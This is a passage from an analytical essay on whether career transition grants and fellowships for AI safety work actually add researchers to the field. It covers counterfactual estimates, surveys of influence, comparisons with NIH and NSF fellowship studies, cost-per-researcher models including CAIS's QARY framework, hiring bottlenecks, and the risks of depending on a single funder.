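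The estimate leaves out where Cai would have ended up without the funding. His internship at SecureBio led to a full-time job there. If he had started several months later, somebody else might have taken the internship and he might have kept to his original plan, or SecureBio might have hired him anyway. He can judge how long his savings would have lasted much better than which jobs would have come up.

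Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, received a career development grant from the same funder and a GovAI fellowship. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says he would probably have entered the field eventually, but that the grant and fellowship together made him useful "much faster than I otherwise would've been". Hobbhahn gives his grants more credit. He had worried about whether leaving a stable career was financially responsible, and the money left him no excuse to stay. He was also encouraged that somebody thought he was worth betting on.

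Hobbhahn is equally sure that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, where he developed his research plans and met early staff. If he needed both the LTFF's money and the place at MATS, the LTFF and MATS can both truthfully claim credit for Apollo, and a donor who adds up their claims will count it twice. Donors can also undercount. If CDTF and BlueDot would both fund the same engineer, neither grant changes anything by itself, because the other funder would have stepped in, yet the engineer might never have moved if both programmes had closed. A grantmaker deciding on one application needs to know what that grant adds, but a donor deciding whether to support career grants at all needs to know their combined effect.

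People answering a funder's questions may give it too much credit because they know it paid them, while others may prefer to think they would have succeeded anyway. Asya Bergal collected accounts from nine people whose work she considers valuable, and only Hobbhahn named a personal grant among his most important influences. The rest mostly mentioned student groups, workshops, mentors and chance meetings. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, planned a three-day trip to the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed six weeks because someone he met at a workshop offered him a teaching job. Bergal chose the accounts to illustrate her argument, so they can't show how often grants matter, but they do show that many things besides grants influence people's careers.

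### Surveys of influence

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had most increased the good they expected to do. It invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and rated highly, most of whom worked on longtermist causes or were interested in them. No question had more than 217 answers. Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, explains how the respondents divided the credit when they named their few largest influences:

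| Influence | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| Organisations | about 40% |
| Particular people, through direct contact | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other content | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion platforms | about 10% |

Rose had thought it plausible that a few field-building efforts mattered over a hundred times as much as the rest. The answers suggested a much flatter distribution, and some individuals had done as much through conversation as whole organisations had. This is mildly discouraging for funders, because it is hard to produce more good conversations by funding them.

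The results also depended on the question format. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when the survey listed it by name, but 13th or 15th when respondents named influences themselves. Some respondents may have been crediting it for organisations it funded. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey came too early to measure the effect of CDTF, whose forerunner opened in 2020.

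Rose admits that the data mainly cover success stories. They include very few people who set out towards this work and then gave up, and nobody the movement put off completely. The same limitation applies to the larger 2023 survey of 329 people by Bergal's team. Sixty per cent of respondents put a programme or organisation that her team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, followed by the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, by 20 per cent. Few people named a funder, with 14 listing Open Philanthropy and seven listing FTX's philanthropic arm. MATS got only six mentions, but it had begun shortly before and the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

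Bergal cautions that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and that people may have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking. Her team tries to correct for this when it uses the results, but no correction can add the people the survey misses, who attended a programme and did not become researchers. If 80 researchers credit a workshop that 200 people attended, it was probably important. If 10,000 people attended, the 80 might have become researchers anyway, and the workshop might even have put others off. The survey results would be the same in both cases. The difference matters for how the team spends its money, and it gave away over $150 million in 2025.

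Surveys of people who have not yet entered the field are more useful for guessing p₀, because they show who is short of money. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers two older ones. In one, only two of 61 people from an introductory course on AI safety planned to seek funding next, while most wanted a job, an internship or a fellowship. In the other, from early 2021, people working in industry were more concerned about funding than academics were. This makes sense because an engineer has a salary to give up, while a doctoral student usually has a stipend already. The samples are small and the field has changed since, but the surveys suggest that a lack of money alone stops fewer people than funders might think, and that it matters more to career changers than to students.

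### Near-misses as a comparison group

Rejected applicants are a natural comparison group for recipients because they wanted to do the same work. But a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the funding, because assessors presumably rejected some people for good reasons. Regression discontinuity deals with this by comparing only applicants close to the cut-off. Suppose a panel scores applicants out of 100 and funds everyone who gets 70 or more. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably very alike, so if those with 71 go on to do noticeably better, the award is the likely cause.

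Sempere's review of LTFF grants, the MATS surveys and Clay's count of LinkedIn profiles all covered only people who were accepted. The LTFF could also have tracked the applicants it narrowly rejected. Someone with access to its managers' scores could still look up what those applicants are doing now, which need not take long with AI tools like those Clay used.

Comparing applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it would require a large enough sample. If 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second entered the field, a study would need about 95 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 40 and 50 per cent, it would need about 385 in each. These figures assume a simple comparison of the two groups, and a full regression discontinuity usually needs more people. The LTFF received 878 applications in the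 year to March 2023, so it might have been able to detect an effect of 20 percentage points but would probably have missed one of 10.

Its scores have another weakness, since managers may have moved borderline applicants they liked above the cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it would then differ in ways unrelated to the funding. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of American postdoctoral fellowships, reports significant limitations in this use of reviewers' scores and recommends checking that the method is valid before using it. A partial lottery would avoid the problem, because chance alone would decide which borderline applicants were funded.

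### Fellowships in other sciences

Public funders of science have much better records, and researchers have used them to study what an early award causes. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) uses all applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Its regression discontinuity estimates show that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent. This implies that unsuccessful applicants published about five papers each over the same period.

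Jacob and Lefgren's earlier paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, examined the NIH's standard research grants, which go to more senior scientists. These grants also added about one publication, but that was only a 7 per cent increase. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effects are small partly because scientists who lose one grant find money elsewhere. If so, the results show the effect of one funder's decision, and removing all the funding would have a much larger effect.

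AI safety funders want to know whether people end up in the field, and publications are a poor measure of that. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, a study of NIH fellowship applicants from 1996 to 2008, comes closer. In that study, a fellowship raised the chance of winning any later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of getting a standard research grant, which usually marks the start of an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

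*Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compares doctoral students who won the US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship with those who received an "honorable mention", which goes to strong applicants but carries no money. The foundation publishes the names of both groups. The researchers took students from the 1995 to 2005 lists and matched them on characteristics such as field, type of university, gender and whether they had already published. They followed the resulting 3,678 people for ten years after the award.

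Winners were 2.5 percentage points more likely to finish their doctorates, compared with a completion rate of about 85 per cent across the whole sample. They were 5.7 percentage points more likely to take a postdoctoral position and 4.3 points more likely to take an academic research job of any kind, but no more likely to start in a tenure-track post. They also published more, and more often with their supervisors, so having their own funding did not isolate them from the laboratory.

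Matching is weaker than regression discontinuity because the reviewers had read reference letters and research proposals that the researchers couldn't see. If winners were slightly better in ways that didn't appear in the data, the estimated effects are too large, modest as they are. But an honourable mention may itself help a career, which would make the estimates too small.

AI safety funders could copy this programme's most useful feature by publishing honourable mentions, with the applicants' consent. This would give applicants who narrowly missed out something for their CVs and give researchers a comparison group. It would suit a doctoral award better than a career transition grant, since an engineer may not want an employer to know about a failed application.

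The effects of early awards can also build up over time. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that in Bol and colleagues' study of Dutch early-career grants, applicants just above the funding line went on to collect more than twice as much research money as those just below it. Some of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants stopped competing. Alexander Turner's series of LTFF grants suggests that the effects of early awards may build up in AI safety as well.

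*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, also found that winners brought in more research income, but it found no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. Among women, however, winners had more citations and influence than non-winners. If the British result is typical, early awards partly determine who gets later grants, and the field gains less than the winners do.

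*Early-career setback and future career impact* points out that rejection may drive away less determined researchers, leaving an unusually determined group. Comparing only those who stay with all the winners would make the award look useless or even harmful. A study of career grants therefore has to count everyone who applied, including the people who went back to their old jobs.

### From medical research to career changes

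The American graduate fellowship closely resembles the doctoral awards in AI safety. Applicants who didn't win it usually paid for their studies by teaching or working on a professor's project, as most machine learning students would without a fellowship. Its small effect on finishing a doctorate therefore probably applies to the AI safety awards too. But AI safety funders care more about what students study, and none of these measurements captures a switch from making robots walk to making AI systems safe. Because an award could cause such a switch, it could be worth the money even if it didn't change a student's chance of graduating.

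Career transition grants are harder to compare. A rejected NIH applicant already has a doctorate and will probably stay in biomedical research on somebody else's grant, while a rejected software engineer may stay in software. A grant could therefore change the engineer's career more, which is a reason to expect effects larger than the 5 to 8 points found for postdoctoral fellows. But career changers may also drop out after six months or turn out to be unsuited to the work, so larger effects aren't certain.

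Effects may also shrink as a field gets more funding. Applications for the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships fell while its budget was doubling, and *Advancing biomedical science* suggests that applicants joined their supervisors' grants instead. AI safety has far more money than it had in 2024, so applicants whom one programme rejects today probably have a better chance of finding a paid place elsewhere than they would have had then, which would raise p₀.

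### The cost of an additional researcher

A hundred grants with an average cost of G add 100 × (p₁ − p₀) people to the field, so

cost per additional researcher = G / (p₁ − p₀).

The 84 career transition grants from BlueDot Impact average about $63,000. Their effect on recipients' chances is unknown, so the table tries several values.

| Assumed change in the chance of entering | People added by 84 grants | Cost of each |
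|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 4 | $1,260,000 |
| 10 points | about 8 | $630,000 |
| 20 points | about 17 | $315,000 |
| 50 points | 42 | $126,000 |

A 50-point change means half the recipients would not have made the move without BlueDot. That is a large effect to expect from a programme that looks for people already taking concrete steps towards the field. Twenty points seems more plausible, but is still several times the effect researchers found for NIH fellows. At $315,000, an additional researcher costs a funder about as much as two years of a mid-level Horizon fellow. That could easily be worthwhile if the person stays for ten years and is hard to replace.

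The formula makes doctoral awards look much less cost-effective. The American graduate fellowship was worth $138,000 under its 2021 terms. Dividing that by a gain of 2.5 percentage points gives $5.5 million for each additional doctorate. The true cost to society is far lower, because the fellowship mostly replaces a salary for teaching or research assistance that somebody else would have paid. The Open Phil AI Fellowship cost about $217,000 per student, so it would have needed to change the careers or research topics of about seven in ten students to match BlueDot's $315,000.

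Two adjustments matter in practice. The new researcher may take a job that another good candidate would have filled. If that happens half the time and the two candidates are equally good, the cost per additional researcher doubles. The formula also ignores people like Cai, who expected to enter the field anyway and got there sooner. If T is how long an additional person stays and d is how much sooner the others start, both in years, then

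added years of work per grant = (p₁ − p₀) × T + p₀ × d.

Suppose 40 per cent of recipients would have entered the field without a grant (p₀), 60 per cent enter with one (p₁), and those who would have come anyway start six months sooner. If they have ten years of work ahead, the average grant adds 2 years of work through new people and 0.2 through earlier starts, at about $29,000 per added year. With only three years left before transformative AI, the figures are 0.6 and 0.2, and each added year costs about $79,000. Earlier starts then account for a quarter of the benefit instead of a tenth. A funder with short timelines therefore has less reason to worry if many of its recipients say they would have entered the field eventually.

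Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes how its effective giving and careers team judged several advising and fellowship programmes by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for their budget. Across causes that include global health and farm animals, the team estimated about $5,500 of social benefit for every dollar. That would mean about $60 billion of benefit from the part of the $13 million that it modelled, roughly 85 per cent. The team calls the numbers early and uncertain. It also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results, and is considering a project to set clearer standards.

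### The Center for AI Safety's model

A researcher who stays for thirty years on an important problem is worth more than one who leaves after two, but in a headcount both count as one additional researcher. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to measure the difference in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model.

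The model multiplies seven factors and adds up the result over sixty years:

Quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) are calculated by multiplying hours by type of job, ability, relevance, productivity, a time discount and the chance of staying in AI, then summing the results over time.

A programme's benefit is the difference between the quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) expected with it and without it. In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist who would then work for 58 years. The programme leads any who become scientists to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million.

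CAIS then made the assumptions more realistic and compared four student programmes with two ways of paying researchers directly.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
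| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| One research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

CAIS rated its own course near the bottom, which suggests that it wasn't using the model to advertise itself. Funding a PhD student scores poorly because, in the model, an hour of a student's work is worth a tenth of a scientist's. The model also excludes work done after the funding ends, so it leaves out the student's later career, which is the main reason to pay for training.

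The estimate for the PhD student is very generous in another respect. CAIS assumes that the student is ten times as able as the average researcher, and that the grant is the only reason the student moves from irrelevant research to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If only one student in five would have worked on something irrelevant without the grant, and the rest would have chosen the same topic anyway, the average benefit falls from 8.7 QARYs to 1.7. That is about 7 QARYs per $1 million, not much better than the Atlas Fellowship.

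The results also depend heavily on the time discount. CAIS treats research done a year from now as worth 20 per cent less than research done today, mainly because early researchers can shape a young field before it grows. It considers 30 per cent plausible too. At 20 per cent, a year of research straight after a five-year doctorate is worth about a third of a year of research today, and at 30 per cent about a sixth. Research that starts after a six-month transition grant keeps 84 to 89 per cent of its value. People who think the best safety research must wait for more advanced models would reverse the discount and favour the doctorate.

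Relevance matters even more, because CAIS estimates that two reasonable views about which research topics are useful could change a programme's result a thousandfold. When CAIS varied most other assumptions, such as fixed costs and students' job prospects, the results changed by less than a factor of about three. The rankings of the student programmes were more stable than their totals, because a high discount rate lowers all the totals.

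CAIS calls its inputs first-pass guesses. It made most of them second-hand after a moment's thought, then adjusted them. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which came from CAIS's own opinions. Another looked through the published code and couldn't find where it set the tenfold difference in ability. The model also counts only technical AI safety research, so it would assign no value to a biosecurity scholar or a Horizon fellow in Congress, however much the funding had changed their career.

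CAIS did not model career transition grants, but its unit can be used to estimate the value of a grant of BlueDot's average size. The estimate assumes that the grant raises by 20 percentage points the chance that somebody starts ten years of safety research in six months' time, and that they would otherwise do nothing relevant. It also assumes that they are of average ability and stay equally productive throughout. If they become a research scientist on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the grant produces about 7 QARYs, or 114 per $1 million, nearly as good as the student group. If they become an engineer, whom CAIS values at a tenth of a scientist, the figure drops to 11 per $1 million. If the engineer's topic is only as relevant as adversarial robustness, it drops to about 1, which is worse than anything in the table.

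## Jobs after the grant, and what happens when funders change course

Any estimate of what a career grant is worth assumes that the recipient will then find years of paid work in the field. That assumption can be wrong even when the funder has picked the right person, because there may be no job for them, or the donor may stop paying before they find one.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, which implies growth of about 40 per cent a year. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The author made the estimate by visiting the websites of a list of organisations and guessing how many staff at each worked on safety.

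The list mistakenly includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, though someone from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But the list probably misses more people than it wrongly includes, because it covers organisations known for AI safety and leaves out many university researchers who study the same problems under another name. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 1,282 AI safety papers among those accepted at major machine learning and AI ethics venues in 2025, up from 160 in 2023 and 34 in 2020. These counts don't give the number of researchers, since most papers have several authors, who may also work on other things. Still, an eightfold rise in two years suggests that far more than 1,100 people now do some safety research, and the students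 among them will soon want jobs.

Other measures depend on what counts as safety. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites LinkedIn data in which AI safety vacancies rose by 91 per cent in a year. LinkedIn's category is broad, and the report's examples include jobs protecting children online, which few career-grant recipients are training for. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimates that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

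### Applicants for each place and each job

MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's selection process, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, or about one in 18. In the summer of 2022, MATS accepted a third of applicants. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, takes about 3 per cent and puts the range for similar programmes at 1 to 5 per cent. These programmes must be rejecting many people who would have done well, because MATS found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated participants.

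Getting into a programme doesn't guarantee a job either. A rough forecast from April 2026 put the number of people finishing technical research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, about twice as many as the 2025 count found in the whole field. If the field grew by another 40 per cent, it would add about 440 posts, or one for every five of those graduates. The true ratio is probably better, because the count of the field is too low, some people take two fellowships and others go back to a degree. Still, the forecast suggests that the career outcomes MATS reports for its alumni are a poor guide to the prospects of people from less famous programmes.

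Few of the advertised jobs are for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four of them (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had senior titles. Adverts also miss some demand for experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that employers often say they would love to hire people with many years of experience but may not advertise those roles.

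Employers who do advertise get far more applications than they can read properly. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side, mentions a special projects job that received 670 applications. According to the interviews and an earlier article, employers spend between 30 seconds and five minutes looking at each candidate. At those speeds, reading all 670 applications would take between just under six hours and 56 hours.

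Yet some of these jobs stay empty for months. One senior applicant went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several applicants had met employers who would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. That caution has some basis, since one organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. But a hiring manager elsewhere routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, so a lack of able people can't fully explain the vacancies.

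### Too few people, or too few employers?

EA Funds thinks the field has plenty of training programmes but too few organisations to employ their graduates. Another funder, Coefficient Giving, thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. The first view would seem more plausible to a junior researcher who has been rejected many times, and the second to a director who can't fill a senior post.

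Both can be true if the field has plenty of beginners but too few experienced researchers. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded, in a post on the EA Forum, that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations without spare supervisors therefore hire only people who need very little help, even when they have the money to hire more.

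Suppose the field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and 500 juniors want the 300 places. Training 50 more juniors fills no additional posts. Anyone who gets a place takes it from somebody else, so the field gains only if the new person is better than the one displaced. Adding ten seniors fills 40 more posts, ten for themselves and 30 for juniors. In this case, a career grant to a beginner is worth much less than the recipient's later success would suggest, unless the beginner eventually becomes a supervisor.

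Teichman expects AI to make the imbalance worse. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would catch, and someone then has to rewrite it. The organisations he spoke to expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. MATS has an interest in how people read these results because it promotes itself to donors as a source of new researchers, but a finding that employers can't absorb juniors isn't good publicity for it.

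Funders can support experienced people from other fields, as CDTF has done since it opened to all career stages, but so far many of these people have also struggled to move into AI safety. The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had 15 years' experience on average, and some called this the hardest career change they had made. Employers had trouble judging qualifications from outside the field and often looked instead for signs that a candidate already belonged to it, such as attending the right events. One commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. Employers lack people who are both experienced and already known to them. A six-month stipend can't make someone both, but a placement with a respected researcher may help, because the hiring managers in Teichman's interviews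 trusted a colleague's reference more than credentials or even publications.

EA Funds and Coefficient Giving both want more founders. In the announcement of its new fund, EA Funds argues that the number of people who try to start an organisation depends partly on how costly it is to try, and that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious AI safety projects, and it thinks many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own. The two funders differ mainly over whom to back. EA Funds wants to make small grants to people who apply without an introduction, while Coefficient Giving increasingly decides what should exist and then recruits someone to build it.

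Ryan Kidd of MATS also wants more founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he says that applications to MATS are growing by half each year from would-be mentors and even faster from would-be participants, while the number of working researchers grows by a quarter. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher would double in less than four years. He admits a conflict of interest, since he runs MATS.

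Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who only wants to enlarge the field could go to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb any number of people, though he thinks the results would often be bad. He expects that many young people who start an "AI safety" organisation will end up selling training material to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought had helped. Habryka answered that these businesses had only recently become very profitable and that many more would follow. If he is right, the field needs founders who understand the risks well, and they are scarcer than people willing to start a company.

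Even Coefficient Giving has trouble hiring. In the spring of 2026 it extended a deadline for grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, and it routinely fills fewer posts than it planned. A commenter on the announcement, who has evaluated grants himself, said he no longer passes such appeals on to his friends because organisations say they desperately need people, thousands of clever applicants put in a lot of work, and then the organisation wants none of them. Coefficient Giving replied that it often hires generalists straight from university, but can take only so many before it needs more managers. Another reader pointed out that the recent graduates it named had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

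Rejection on this scale can drive people away. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from about 20 organisations, nearly half of which recommend BlueDot. That is little help to applicants who have already taken BlueDot's courses. Horizon does better with the strongest applicants its Career Accelerator rejects. It invites them to a workshop in Washington at its own expense and puts them on lists of recommended candidates. Helping applicants who narrowly miss out probably costs a funder less than recruiting and training new people.

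### Competing with AI companies for staff

METR, which tests advanced AI models, had 35 staff in August 2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said she could raise the money to make the team many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview.

InternetUA reports a maximum salary of $325,000 for a data scientist on an OpenAI safety team and $285,000 for an Anthropic analyst who enforces its usage rules. METR's top salary is higher than either, but the jobs are different. Shares in a fast-growing AI company can also be worth more than the salary, and a small non-profit can't match them.

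Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries. As long as the number of experienced researchers stays the same, a raise mostly moves them between employers. The field gains if METR hires someone who was making models more powerful, but not much if it hires from another safety non-profit, which then has the same vacancy. Paying junior researchers more wouldn't create the supervisors they need.

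A grant recipient who has spent six months retraining and has no offer from a non-profit may take a job at a company because their savings have run out. Bergal would probably count a safety job there as a success, while FLI would probably count it as a loss.

### When the money stops

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in early 2022 and quickly became one of the largest funders of this work. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Anyone who had left a job because of such a promise now had neither the job nor the grant. People who had already been paid had to worry about returning the money, because those who manage a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed.

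The damage also reached people FTX had never funded. Linchuan Zhang of the LTFF approved $71,000 for Solomon Sia to study how American regulators could treat prediction markets. In notes published by Bergal and colleagues, Zhang judged that a connection with effective altruism had slightly helped this work in 2022 but moderately hindered it in 2023. Sia and his collaborator disagreed and still found the connection helpful.

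The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term causes. The new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had $993,000 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of grants that cleared the new bar. Of 100 people who would have received a grant in early 2022, about 28 would have been turned down a year later with the same applications, another 29 told to wait, and 43 funded. For someone deciding whether to accept another job, being on hold may be worse than a rejection, because the money might still come.

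In August 2026 the LTFF closed for almost the opposite reason. Other funders had set up large programmes, and donors were preparing for a wave of new money from AI company staff. Its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do than assess small grants part-time. Another reason was the legal difficulty of paying individuals. He thought the Centre for Effective Altruism's caution about such grants was reasonable but didn't want to keep working under those constraints.

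Funders can change direction even when they have plenty of money. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for AI proposals so that staff could spend time recruiting founders, and FLI paused the Buterin fellowships without citing cost. Applicants could not have predicted either decision from the funders' accounts.

### Depending on one funder

Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022. The LTFF wanted to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, so for six months in 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars to every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

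While the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, Habryka advised people in an online discussion not to leave a job for one year of its support. He argued that changing careers usually takes longer than a year, and that the second year's money might depend on fitting the donors' political priorities or the funder's concern for its reputation. He said he would also ignore informal promises of future grants from this funder or most others.

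He thought that Open Philanthropy avoided work that might make it or Dustin Moskovitz look strange or lose them allies. His examples included the possible suffering of AI systems, the welfare of wild animals, and AI policy work with conservatives. In his account, people notice who loses funding and adjust, without anyone telling a grantee to drop a subject. He said he was speculating about behaviour that is hard to observe from outside, though he was confident of the general pattern. He also had a stake, because his organisation, Lightcone, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy.

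Mathieu Putz, replying for the CDTF programme, said that most recipients knew its grants were one-off. If so, the funder has no renewal to withhold, and Habryka's warning applies better to independent researchers who depend on repeated grants. Habryka accepted that short grants were often reasonable, but he still worried about recipients' jobs afterwards, since few organisations had money for the work he considered good. A CDTF recipient who never needs a renewal may still apply to employers that depend on the same donor.

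Others in the discussion thought Habryka had gone too far. One asked whether the restrictions amounted to more than avoiding conservative projects and the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong to which Habryka belongs. Habryka recorded that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research rejected his guess that Redwood could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Shlegeris was right, at least by 2026, when Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Habryka had called himself quite uncertain about Redwood and said the situation might change within a year or two. The Redwood grant isn't evidence about the subjects he thought most at risk. For one of these, whether AI systems can suffer, the Transformative AI Fund now accepts applications, but it expects them to be a small minority of its grants.

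Having more funders helps less if their money comes from the same place. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are among the donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons, so an applicant who goes there to avoid relying on Coefficient Giving may still receive Moskovitz's money, although different people will judge the application. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. He asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose, say, 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported getting an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher.

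If two funders each have a 10 per cent chance of stopping, for unrelated reasons, both will stop about 1 per cent of the time. If an AI crash would stop both, the chance of losing both is close to 10 per cent, and the second funder offers almost no protection. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that money for AI safety might matter less after a crash. That may be true for the field, but the recipient would still have to pay rent, and would be looking for work at the same time as laid-off AI company engineers.

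### Making a grant safer to accept

The gap between a grant and a job can be expensive. Suppose an engineer with a six-month grant spends $5,000 a month and takes eight months to get the right job, as in the slowest case above. If she starts applying after four months, she will go six months without income and need $30,000 in savings. If she starts after one month, she will go three months without income and need $15,000, but she will have to apply before she has much new work to show.

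Habryka suggested negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding another funder who would agree to step in. With longer awards, the same budget supports fewer people, but a funder could reduce this effect by adopting BlueDot's rule that recipients return unspent money when they find a job. If 60 per cent of recipients found work after six months and the rest after twelve, a funder that promised everyone a year would pay for 8.4 months on average (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 12). It would have to keep the rest of the money in reserve until it knew who needed it. Some people might look for work less urgently, but the funder would see from weekly reports like BlueDot's who had stopped trying.

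A recipient who gets the whole grant at the start is protected if the funder closes, but one who is paid monthly may lose the remaining payments. Funders like instalments because they can stop paying when a project fails. A compromise would be to keep recipients paid three months ahead, which would give them about as much notice as many employees get.

Savings protect a person whatever the donors do, but people who already have them are the least likely to need a grant. For those without savings, a funder could include three months' living costs in the budget, to be returned if a job comes in time. For the engineer above, that would add $15,000 to the grant, and she could apply after a month without using her own money. Applicants can also lower the risk by asking their employer for unpaid leave instead of resigning. CDTF supports sabbaticals, so its grants fit this arrangement well. BlueDot's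 ban on side jobs doesn't obviously rule it out, since someone on unpaid leave isn't working, but an applicant should ask before signing.
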